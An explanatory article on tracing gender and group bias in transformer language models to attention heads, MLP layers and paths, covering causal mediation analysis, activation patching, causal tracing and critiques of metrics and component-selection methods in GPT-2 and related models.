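# Tracing bias to attention heads, MLP layers and paths in transformer language models

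## What is being traced, and between which parts of a transformer?

A language model takes text and gives every possible next word a probability. Because such models learn from human writing, they pick up its social associations along with its grammar. After "The nurse said that", a model will often give "she" a much higher probability than "he", although nothing in the sentence indicates the nurse's gender. Most research on such bias, whether by gender, race, religion or some other grouping, compares what models write. A smaller group of researchers try to find which internal parts of the model make "she" more likely after "nurse", and by what route. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct the computation inside a trained neural network.

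The nurse sentence comes from Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their worked example, "she" has a probability of 22.4% as the next word and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities are 2.4% and 31.5%. They mainly studied GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that researchers still use because the smaller ones are manageable to analyze. The aim of tracing is to find where the model uses the noun to choose a pronoun, between the second word of the sentence and the prediction after the fourth.

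### Following the prompt through the model

GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, so its computation at each word can use only that word and the ones before it. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units for which it has stored vectors. Common words are usually one token each, so this prompt has four. Each token starts as a vector, which in a small model is a list of several hundred numbers. This is the first value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every later part of the model adds its output to this vector rather than overwriting it.

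The parts of a transformer are arranged in layers. GPT-2 small, the version of GPT-2 used in most of this work, has 12 layers, each containing 12 attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023, *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*), for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Researchers usually call any part they can intervene on separately a component, whether it is a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron inside an MLP layer.

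An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. At position *i* its output is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to that position, and W is a matrix fixed in training. (The sum runs over the current position and all earlier ones.) The weights settle what the head attends to, and they change with every prompt. The matrix settles what it copies from there, and it stays the same. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that these two are completely separable, and it is worth holding on to this, since a head that attends to "nurse" need not be copying anything about gender.

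Both halves are known for three heads in late layers of GPT-2 small, which completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that these heads attend strongly from the last position to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. They tested the copying separately by applying each head's matrix to the vectors of many names. The input name was among the five words the result most favoured in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. A head that did the same with the gender associated with "nurse" would be an obvious candidate for a source of bias.

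An MLP layer, by contrast, transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a large set of pattern detectors, in which each neuron compares the current vector with a stored pattern and adds a fixed output vector in proportion to the match. An MLP layer could therefore add an association with women at the word "nurse", but it could not move that association to the word "that", where the model makes its prediction. Chintam and colleagues reason that if the last word of the prompt itself holds no information about gender, attention heads must have brought that information from other positions.

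After the twelfth layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### Why the output is a sum

Since every component only adds to the residual stream, the vector that reaches the unembedding is the starting vector of the last token plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have added at that position. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding up, so Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as

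(token vector) · U + Σ (output of each head) · U + Σ (output of each MLP layer) · U

where U is the unembedding matrix. For GPT-2 small that is 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms, and each one has a definite contribution to the score of "she" and to the score of "he".

Layer normalisation rescales the vector before each component reads it and again before the unembedding, by an amount that depends on the whole vector. The sum is therefore exact only if one holds the scale at the value it had in that particular run. People generally just do this. Wang and colleagues tried to account for the final rescaling more carefully and got much the same results.

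A more serious limit is that the 157 terms are outputs at the last position only. What the early layers do at "nurse" appears in the list only if a later head copies it to the last position. Later components can also cancel a term in the list. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents a four-layer model in which later components write the negative of what an earlier one wrote. The earlier component's term still appears to push the output in a direction that the model has cancelled. The sum is a good first look at which components affect the output directly, but it doesn't show where their content came from.

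### Edges, paths and circuits

Tracing how bias passes from one component to another requires looking at the connections between them. The input to a component in the middle of the model is the sum of the token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. One can therefore change a single term in that sum, such as what head 3 of layer 5 contributes to the MLP in layer 9, while every other component still receives the head's original output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses this to define a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges are the direct connections by which one component's output enters a later component's input. Each component has an edge to every component downstream of it, however many layers lie between them.

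*Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) counts 32,491 candidate edges in GPT-2 small, as do Hanna and colleagues. The total can be reproduced by counting the sources available to each component. A head in the first layer can receive only the token vector. A head in the second can also receive the outputs of the 12 heads and one MLP layer from the first layer, which makes 14 sources, and by the twelfth layer there are 144. Each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key together set the attention weights, and the value is what the head copies. Counting all three inputs gives 31,320 edges into heads. The MLP layers, which also receive the heads of their own layer, account for another 1,014 edges, and the final logits for 157.

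The total depends on those conventions. With one input per head instead of three, it would fall to 11,611. Khadka (2026), who uses the same graph in *MechRL*, calls the level of detail a modelling choice. That choice can make edge counts hard to compare across models. Prama and colleagues list 810,703 edges for GPT-2 Large but only 542,257 for Llama-2 7B, a Meta model with about nine times as many parameters. The Llama figure can be reproduced by counting one input per head and dropping the edges from heads to the MLP in the same layer. Under the GPT-2 convention, it would be nearly 1.6 million.

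A path is a chain of edges from an input token to the output. In the nurse example, a path might run from the token "nurse" through an early MLP layer at the same position, then through a head that copies the result to "that", and then to the logits. There are far more paths than edges. Within a layer, a path can skip the attention heads or go through one of the twelve, which gives 13 options. It cannot go through two because the heads work in parallel. It can then skip the MLP layer or go through it, which doubles the options to 26. Over twelve layers, that makes 26¹², or about 10¹⁷ paths, which is too many to test one at a time. Counting token positions would raise the number further, because each head may take its information from any of several tokens.

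Elhage and colleagues show that in a simplified transformer with no MLP layers, the output for given attention weights is exactly a sum with one term per path. This no longer holds in a real model, because MLP layers are nonlinear. In a real model, a path is better understood as a route along which a researcher can let a change travel while holding the rest of the model fixed. This technique is called path patching.

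Researchers hope to find a circuit, a subset of components and edges that they claim produces a given behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary-and-John sentence contains 26 heads.

### What counts as bias

In these studies, "bias" refers narrowly to a systematic difference in the model's output when only the entity token (the word that names the person, profession or group) or only the framing around it changes. For instance, Prama and colleagues study whether a model continues a sentence more warmly when the sentence refers to a group as "we" rather than "they".

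Vig and colleagues define an unbiased model as one that gives "he" and "she" equal probability after a profession. One might object that a good predictor of text should favor "she" after "nurse", because most nurses are women. Choosing between these standards is a decision about what models should do, which experiments on attention heads can't settle.

The definition should also exclude gender differences that follow from a word's meaning. "The man said that" makes the model favour "he", and this difference is also caused by the entity token, but no one wants to remove it. The list of professions that Vig and colleagues used has crowdsourced ratings for both definitional and stereotypical gender, so "actress" counts as female by definition and "nurse" as female by stereotype. It is much less clear that the model distinguishes the two, because the same heads may well carry gender information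 to the end of the sentence in both cases.

Experiments typically compare an original, or clean, prompt with a corrupted one that differs only in the entity or its framing. Vig and colleagues filled 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, all of them single tokens, and replaced each female-stereotyped profession with "man" and each male-stereotyped one with "woman". This changes the output a lot, which makes the responsible components easier to find. But because the swap replaces a word associated with a gender by stereotype with one that is gendered by definition, a component that only carries gender information will respond to it, as will one that adds the stereotype. Prama and colleagues use two other corruptions, either replacing the identity with a placeholder such as "abc" or keeping the identity and changing "we" to "they". These remove different information, so there is no reason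 to expect them to identify the same components.

Scoring a pair requires a bias metric. Vig and colleagues divide the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun by that of the stereotypical one. This gives 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14, for the nurse and 31.5/2.4, or about 13.1, for the man; a value of 1 means the model favours neither pronoun. Hanna and colleagues instead use the logit difference, which for a female-stereotyped profession is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". Softmax divides every word's exponentiated logit by the same total, so a difference between logits equals the difference between log probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. The logit difference is therefore the negative natural logarithm of Vig's ratio, about 2.0 for the nurse and −2.6 for the man.

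The logit difference has two practical advantages. It is linear in the final vector, so (with the scale held fixed) each of the 157 terms contributes its own share, and the shares add up to the total. It also averages sensibly. Ratios of 0.14 and 7.1 are equally lopsided in opposite directions, but their mean is 3.6, while the matching logit differences cancel. Both metrics cover only two words. "He" and "she" together have about a quarter of the probability after "The nurse said that" and a third after "The man said that", so the metrics leave out most of the probability. Bias between groups often has no natural pair of words to compare, and Prama and colleagues instead take the probability of positive words among the most likely continuations and subtract that of negative ones.

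### Reading information and using it

To find out whether a model uses information about gender, one has to change something inside the model and watch the output. Another method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from an activation (the vector at some point in the model) whether the prompt was about a man or a woman. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that high probing accuracy does not mean that the information matters for the model's prediction, and that under some conditions probes can beat chance on linguistically meaningless noise. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) examines how models answer requests to draft workplace documents. Names signed at the end of a request leave a trace in nearly the same places in the model as a style of writing more common among women,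 with hedges and tag questions, but only the style changed the answers. The traces were found in a small Llama model, while most of the output tests were run on GPT-4, so the two results come mostly from different models.

Two basic ways to trace bias to a component are patching and ablation. Patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. For example, a head's output from "The man said that" can be put into the run on "The nurse said that" to see whether "he" becomes more likely relative to "she". Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average or its value on another input.

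## How is the effect of one head or neuron on a biased output measured?

Patching a component changes the model's output. To use that change to measure the component's part in the bias, Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis, which divides a treatment's effect among the routes by which it acts. In the standard example, a drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Part of the drug's effect on the disease therefore passes through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, the treatment is a change to the prompt, the outcome is the bias metric, and the mediator is the component being studied.

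Researchers can compute each effect in a language model because they can run the same sentence repeatedly and set any activation to any value. This makes the analysis easier than in medicine, where researchers cannot observe the same patient both with and without a drug and so need assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

### Total, direct and indirect effect

Write y(p, z) for the ratio of "he" to "she" when the model runs on prompt p while the component under study has the value that it takes on prompt z. In an ordinary run p and z are the same, which gives the two ratios already worked out: about 0.14 for y(nurse, nurse) and 13.1 for y(man, man). The mixed cases, y(nurse, man) and y(man, nurse), require patching. Vig and colleagues express every effect relative to the unmodified sentence:

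Total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

Direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

Indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect takes two ordinary runs. For the nurse it is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6, so the ratio becomes more than 90 times as large when "man" replaces "nurse". (Without the intermediate rounding it would be 93.8.)

To measure a head's indirect effect, one patches its activation from the man sentence into the run on the nurse sentence and lets all later components recompute. To measure its direct effect, one patches its activation from the nurse sentence into the run on the man sentence, so the rest of the model responds to the new word while the head's activation stays the same.

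"Direct" and "indirect" have slightly different meanings here than in everyday use. The direct effect covers every route that avoids the head, including routes through the other 143 heads. The indirect effect includes any changes the patched value causes in later components.

The measured effect also depends on what is taken as the component's value. In their experiments on heads, Vig and colleagues replaced only the attention weights. A patched head attends to the words it would have attended to under the other prompt, but it still copies information from the current prompt at those words. A head that attends equally to the profession in both sentences, but copies a female association from one and a male association from the other, would therefore have an indirect effect of zero. Their "neurons" are the individual numbers in the vector at the profession word, taken after each layer and at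 the initial word embedding, so they are part of the residual stream rather than the inside of an MLP layer.

The experiments on heads and neurons also use different prompts. The neuron experiments use the profession sentences, while the head experiments use sentences from WinoBias and Winogender, two collections for testing whether a model resolves pronouns by stereotype. One example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the model continues with "was caring", "she" is presumably the nurse. If it continues with "was screaming", "she" is presumably the farmer. The bias metric is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the change to the prompt replaces "she" with "he".

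These collections are small, with 160 usable sentences in the WinoBias development set and 44 in Winogender. For the main results, Vig and colleagues also dropped every sentence with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of the rest. This left 87 WinoBias sentences for GPT-2 small and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The results on heads therefore come from prompts on which the model shows the expected bias.

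### What happens when one averages ratios

On the profession sentences, the average total effect for GPT-2 small is 112.3, about 450 times the WinoBias figure. Vig and colleagues suggest that the source of bias is more explicit in the profession sentences, which seems right, but dividing by the starting ratio also magnifies the difference. A few prompts with a very small starting ratio can dominate the average. Suppose that "man" raises the ratio to 13 for two professions, from 0.5 for one and from 0.01 for the other. Their total effects are 25 and 1,299, and the mean, 662, is far from both.

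Some of this variation comes from the templates. With "woman" as the subject, "she" is from 2.5 to 45.1 times as likely as "he", depending on which of the 17 templates is used. When Vig and colleagues measured "they" instead and replaced the profession with "person", the starting probabilities were lower but much more uniform. The average total effects were then between 7.5 and 12.5 for the four GPT-2 models from the distilled version to GPT-2 Large.

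Another problem is that the two labels in their breakdown by profession are probably swapped. For GPT-2 small, they report an average of 129.4 for female-stereotyped professions, 15.2 for male-stereotyped ones and 112.3 overall, which would require 85% of the prompts to be about female-stereotyped professions. But their list, without the words that are gendered by definition, has 26 female-stereotyped professions and 122 male-stereotyped ones. The averages for the other four GPT-2 models imply a female-stereotyped share of 81 or 82%, which is almost exactly the share of male-stereotyped professions in the list. If the labels are swapped, the average is higher for male-stereotyped professions, so the explanation they offer, that society sees women's professions more narrowly, is for a gap in the opposite direction.

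The logit difference avoids most of these problems. Changing "nurse" to "man" shifts it by about 4.6, and the total effects for the two invented professions are 3.3 and 7.2.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared metrics on several tasks and recommended the logit difference, partly because it detects components that push against the correct answer, which the probability of that answer can miss. They also divide each effect by the difference between the two unpatched runs, so 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it reproduced the whole change. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also gives most weight to the logit difference where metrics disagree. Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with three other metrics, none of them the plain logit difference, and found the same broad patterns, though the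 effects looked less sparse in absolute terms.

The scale can also change how important a single head looks. A head might move the logit difference by 0.5 towards "he" when it switches from its nurse value to its man value, whatever the other components are doing. That is 11% of the total shift in logit difference. On the ratio scale, the head's indirect effect is 0.65, less than 1% of the total effect of 92.6. If one starts from the man sentence and restores the head's nurse value, the ratio falls from 13.1 to 8.0. In the units of the total effect, that is a drop of 37, or 40% of the total, even though the head's contribution to the logits is the same in both cases.

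### How few components are enough

Vig and colleagues studied five sizes of GPT-2, from a distilled version with 82 million parameters to GPT-2 XL with 1.6 billion. The total effect mostly rises with size on WinoBias, from 0.12 to 1.05, but shows no clear trend on the profession sentences. In a randomly initialised GPT-2 small, the total effect is only 0.07 on WinoBias and 0.12 on the professions, so the bias comes from training.

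One main finding is that the effects are sparse. In GPT-2 small on WinoBias, patching the attention weights of 10 of the 144 heads has as large an effect as patching all of them. In the four models up to GPT-2 Large, 6 to 8% of heads are enough to match the full effect on WinoBias, and 4 or 5% on Winogender. In GPT-2 small, 4% of neurons are enough to match the full effect on the profession sentences.

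Ten heads can match the effect of all 144 partly because the other 134 cancel each other out. Vig and colleagues found that many heads and neurons reduce the effect. Adding more of the components that increase the effect raises the joint effect above that of the full set, and adding those that reduce it brings it back down.

Two other models that predict text from left to right, Transformer-XL and XLNet, gave similar results for heads. Results were mixed for BERT and its relatives, which fill in blanks. These models have no single natural way to score a continuation of several words, and whether the effects in BERT-large looked sparse depended on the scoring method the researchers used.

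Vig and colleagues found that indirect effects combine differently for heads and neurons. For heads, the sum of the separate effects differs from the joint effect of patching them all by 0.7 to 11.3%. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects add up to 4.0, but the joint effect is 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures are 2.9 and 225.2. They conclude that neurons act synergistically, each amplifying the effects of the others.

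That may well be true, but a gap of this kind is weak evidence for it, because independent effects on a ratio multiply. If one component multiplies the ratio by 1 + a and another independently multiplies it by 1 + b, the joint effect is a + b + ab. With many components, the product terms make up most of the joint effect. A hundred neurons that each raise the ratio by 5%, without interacting on the logit scale, have separate effects that sum to 5 and a joint effect of about 130. The corresponding figures for the distilled model are 6.8 and 130.9. This similarity doesn't show that the real neurons are independent, since the set contains the vector after every layer and so counts much of the same information repeatedly. Settling the question would require repeating the comparison on logit differences.

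### Choosing a set of components

To show that 10 of the 144 heads suffice, researchers must first find the right 10. There are nearly 800 trillion possible sets, too many to test, so Vig and colleagues use two shortcuts. Top-k selection measures each head separately and takes the k heads with the largest effects, which needs 144 patched runs per prompt. Greedy selection starts with the head that has the largest effect, then repeatedly adds the head that gives the largest combined effect with those already chosen. Choosing 10 heads this way takes about 1,400 patched runs.

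The extra computation in greedy selection gives some protection against redundancy. If two heads supply the same information, top-k may select both, while greedy selection will skip one because it adds little to the other. Neither method is good at finding heads that matter only in combination, since neither head looks useful alone. Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value only if adding a component never lowers the value and brings diminishing returns. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that their measure has neither property. For neurons, greedy selection required too much computation, so they used top-k and added neurons in blocks of 96.

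Gradient descent can also choose the set of units to overwrite. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) trained a mask to mark these units, penalizing both the number of units and changes to the model's other predictions. Their model was an LSTM, an older kind of network, with 1,300 hidden units. On Vig's profession data, overwriting an average of 5.7 units at the profession word reversed the model's preference between "he" and "she" in 95.8% of cases.

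This is an impressively small number, but it answers a slightly different question. De Cao and colleagues also trained the values that they wrote into those units, instead of taking them from a run on another sentence. They found units that can control the pronoun when set to suitable values. Those units need not carry the association between "nurse" and "she" in an ordinary run. (Chintam and colleagues later compared three selection methods in GPT-2 small with a view to removing the bias.)

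### Tracing many components at once

Top-k relies on the assumption that components do together roughly what they do alone. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, tested this on pairs in GPT-2 small by computing

effect of patching i and j together − effect of patching i − effect of patching j

which is zero if the effects add up. For pairs of heads in layers 6, 8 and 9, on WinoBias, the differences range from about −0.0004 to 0.005. For pairs of whole MLP layers, on the profession sentences, they range from about −37 to 11.

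Yan and colleagues present both as evidence that single-component tracing falls short, but the figures for heads look more like support for the 2020 result. Their best set of 14 heads on WinoBias has a joint effect of 0.111, and the largest deviation for a pair is under 5% of that. The deviations for MLP layers are large and may again come partly from multiplying ratios. Negative deviations are harder to explain that way if both layers raise the ratio, because two independent increases would give a positive difference. The negative deviations suggest that some MLP layers make overlapping contributions.

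Their own method is a learned mask that keeps Vig's kind of patch. Each component gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and its value in the patched run becomes

(1 − mᵢ) · (value computed in the current run) + mᵢ · (value from the other prompt)

At mᵢ = 1 this is an ordinary patch and at mᵢ = 0 there is no patch. Because the bias metric now changes smoothly with the mask, gradient descent can adjust all the numbers at the same time. It minimises

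1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ · Σ mᵢ + λ₂ · Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The fraction shrinks as the effect grows, and it stays in a manageable range even when the ratio is very large. The λ₁ term penalises large sets. The λ₂ term is greatest when every mᵢ is 0.5, so it discourages half-patched components, which would mean little when each head must be either included or excluded. Every mᵢ starts at 0.5, and both penalties increase during training. After each pass through the data, the algorithm keeps the components whose mᵢ is above 0.5 and stops when the set is small enough.

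On GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, and the 44 Winogender sentences, Yan and colleagues report these results:

| Selection method | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7.23 |
| Top-k | 0.191 | 0.205 | 2.76 |
| Greedy | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357.28 |
| Learned mask | 0.203 | 0.233 | 1.56 |

The paper reports that the mask is 1.76 times as fast as top-k and 229 times as fast as greedy selection, and it comes close to the greedy result. Top-k also does well, reaching 92% of the greedy effect with 10% of heads. It is the fastest method on the two smallest models, which have few heads to test. Its running time grows with the number of heads, and on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200, it takes 29 minutes, compared with 3.5 for the mask.

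On Llama-3.2-1B, a newer Meta model, top-k behaves erratically. With 10% of heads on Winogender, its effect is 0.450, compared with 0.366 for the mask. As the set grows, the effect of top-k falls, while the mask's rises to 2.449 at 40%. On WinoBias, the top-k set at 10% does worse than the best random set.

Sets with similar effects can contain different heads. Yan and colleagues compared the selections in GPT-2 small using Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The similarity was 0.64 between the mask and greedy selection, which for sets of equal size means sharing about 78% of their heads. It was 0.44 between the mask and top-k, or about 61% shared for sets of equal size. Which heads are identified as responsible for gender bias therefore depends partly on the search method.

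The results for neurons are much stranger. (Neurons here are the individual numbers in an MLP layer's output, which is again not the usual meaning.) In GPT-2 medium, replacing the profession with "man" or "woman" has an average effect of 116 on the profession sentences. With up to 5% of neurons, top-k reaches an effect of 103 and the mask reaches 68 million, which is more than half a million times the effect of changing the word. The search has more likely found a mixture of activations from two sentences that never occurs in a real sentence, and to which the model responds extremely strongly, than the place where the model keeps its association between nurses and women. Searching for the largest possible effect makes such solutions more likely. Yan and colleagues note that one could instead look for the smallest set that reaches a given effect, and a target equal to the total effect would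 at least rule out such solutions.

### Two different sums

The third finding of 2020 was that gender bias is decomposable, meaning that the total effect is close to the sum of the indirect effect, which passes through a mediator, and the direct effect, which goes around it. This is compatible with strong interactions between components because decomposability concerns a single mediator, which may be one head or all heads taken as a unit. The non-additivity that Yan and colleagues measured concerns several mediators, whose separate indirect effects may not add up to their joint effect.

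Direct and indirect effects can add up to the total effect even when the separate effects of individual neurons do not, as in Vig's neuron experiment. Together, the neurons make up the entire vector at the changed word, and all information about the change has to pass through that vector. The direct effect is therefore zero and the indirect effect equals the total effect of 112.3 by definition, but the neurons' separate effects add up to only 4.0.

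For attention heads, the decomposition is a real empirical result. Subtracting the direct and indirect effects from the total effect leaves

[y(man, man) − y(man, nurse) − y(nurse, man) + y(nurse, nurse)] / y(nurse, nurse)

This remainder is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. It is zero if changing the head's value has the same effect in both sentences. Vig and colleagues checked this on WinoBias, where one sentence has "she" and the other has "he", by fitting a line to the two versions of the effect across all heads and examples. The slope was 1.04 and the intercept 0.00, but the R² was 0.78, so individual cases still varied a fair amount around the line. They also found that the indirect effect of all heads together exceeds the direct effect in every GPT-2 model except the distilled one. Some direct effect is expected because "he" may make "was caring" less likely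 whoever it refers to.

The interaction was small in this test because replacing one pronoun with another changes very little in either the component's output or everything that bypasses the component. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that the interaction cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how much the new prompt changes the component's output, how much it changes everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves.

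*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) gives a small example of where the curvature comes from. If a later part of the model multiplies two quantities, changing one by δ₁ and the other by δ₂ adds a term δ₁δ₂ that neither change produces alone. Attention involves such products throughout, because it multiplies weights by the content they apply to. The ratio metric adds another product, as with the imaginary head whose effect was 0.65 from one side and 37 from the other. This extra product hardly matters on WinoBias, where a total effect of 0.25 is close to its logarithmic equivalent of 0.22, but it would matter a great deal on the profession sentences.

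Outside such mild cases, the measured effect depends on which sentence receives the patch. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by patching in both directions on a gender-bias task from Vig's work, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.60. On the name-completion task, they raised the logit difference by 2.58 when they patched one late head's value from the original sentence into the altered one, but lowered it by only 0.29 when they patched the head's value from the altered sentence into the original. This head ranks first of all 144 when patched in the first direction and twelfth when patched in the second.

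Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the joint effect of a set of components equals the sum of their single effects plus an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group within the set. Patching one component at a time misses these interaction terms, which can be large. Ablating all 144 heads lowers the logit difference on the name task by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating only the 26 heads of the known circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports a joint effect of 1.30 for eleven heads on the same task, whose single effects sum to 0.67. The difference results from self-repair, in which later components make up for an ablated one. The effects of random sets of eleven heads are roughly additive. Ten heads have 1,013 interaction terms, so in practice one patches the whole set and compares the result with the sum of the single effects.

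## At which layers and words is information about a person or group used?

An MLP layer runs at every token of the prompt, so an effect measured for the whole layer doesn't show whether the layer matters at "nurse", "said" or "that". To find out, one can patch a single layer at a single token, repeat this for every layer and token, and arrange the effects in a grid. Many researchers use the name causal tracing specifically for this kind of map. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual procedure to study facts rather than bias.

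### Restoring one vector at a time

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL should continue with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues searched for the vectors that carry this answer by running the prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store the residual stream at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of such vectors, so the model mostly loses track of what the sentence is about.
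3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite the vector at one layer and one token with the stored clean one. Everything after that point runs as usual.

Here, the total and indirect effects are differences in the probability of "Seattle" rather than changes in a ratio. The total effect is its probability in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run, and the indirect effect is its probability in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

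The third run is repeated for each cell of the grid. A high value means that the vector in that cell is enough to restore the answer, but it does not show that the model needs that vector.

Over 1,000 facts, the correct word had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring a single vector recovered a large part of this difference in two regions of the grid. One is the last few layers at the last token, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from the final vector there. The other is at the last token of the subject, with a peak at layer 15 of 48 (counting from 0), where restoring one vector recovered 8.7 percentage points on average, almost half of the difference.

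The peak comes at layer 15 rather than layer 0 because the subject has several tokens. If it had only one, restoring that token's starting vector would undo the corruption, so the effect would be largest at layer 0 and decline from there. With a longer name, restoring the last token's starting vector leaves the other tokens noisy, and the last token's vector takes some layers to gather what they contribute. This matters for bias because the entity is often a single token.

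The last token of a name isn't always the most important one. When the model names the maker of "Windows Media Player", the vector at "Windows" matters most. When it places the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" in Tokyo, "Electric" contributes little.

To measure the effects of attention and MLP layers separately, Meng and colleagues restored only the attention output or only the MLP output, instead of the whole vector. Doing this in a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the best window of MLP layers raised the probability of the correct word by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention had the larger effect, and restoring a window of attention layers centred on layer 32 raised the probability from 8.5% to 16.5%.

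### Freezing the MLP layers

A vector restored at layer 5 affects the output only through the later components that use it. To test whether these include the MLP layers, Meng and colleagues repeated the restorations with the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. This prevented the MLP layers at that token from responding to the restored vector, while later heads could still use it.

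When the MLP layers were frozen, restoring vectors in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but restoring them in higher layers still had most of its effect. This suggests that the MLP layers in between add something the answer depends on, and that the higher vectors already contain it. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern.

### Three stages of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completes correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They propose three stages:

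1. Early MLP layers enrich the vector at the last subject token with many associations.
2. Information from the rest of the prompt, here "is owned by", moves to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use that information to extract the right association from the subject's vector.

For the first stage, Geva and colleagues multiplied the subject's vector at each layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the list for "Iron Man" includes "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rises through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the output of ten early MLP layers at the subject's token to zero cut this share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention. They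 acknowledge that reading early vectors this way is only approximate, but the effect of removing the MLP layers is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

Blocking attention provides evidence that information moves from the subject to the last position. Setting the attention weights from the last position to the subject's tokens to zero, over a band of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J, lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% when the band was in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and the critical layers for those words came earlier. The last position therefore seems to receive the question before the answer. Information could still have travelled between the same words below the blocked band, so the experiment identifies important transfers but doesn't rule out others.

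The test for extraction was whether, in at least one layer, the word that attention promoted most at the last position matched the model's final prediction. It did in 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the figure for attention to 30.2%. The heads do more than pass on the strongest association, because the correct word ranks about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector just before extraction.

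In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL, some head's fixed matrix alone maps one of the subject's tokens to the answer, ranking it among the top ten words. These mappings are spread over 150 heads. If gender works similarly, the early MLP layers might add an association with women at "nurse", but a late head's matrix might also supply some of it, even when a map has a bright patch at "nurse".

### Gender bias in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

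In *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied Meng's procedure to 1,000 sentences about professions, such as "The nurse is crying because". They measured bias as the absolute difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she". The procedure's corruption step lowered this difference by an average of 0.229 in GPT-2 XL and 0.354 in GPT-J.

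Their maps again show large effects in two places, in MLP layers near the bottom of the model at the last token of the profession and in attention layers near the top at the last token of the sentence. Both effects are more pronounced in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL, some upper MLP layers, around layer 35, also contribute. The freezing test gave the same result as it had for facts. When the MLP layers were frozen, restoring vectors in the bottom layers no longer had an effect, while the effect of restoring them in the top layers hardly changed. Cai and colleagues conclude that the lower MLP layers generate the gender information at the profession and that upper attention layers pick it up.

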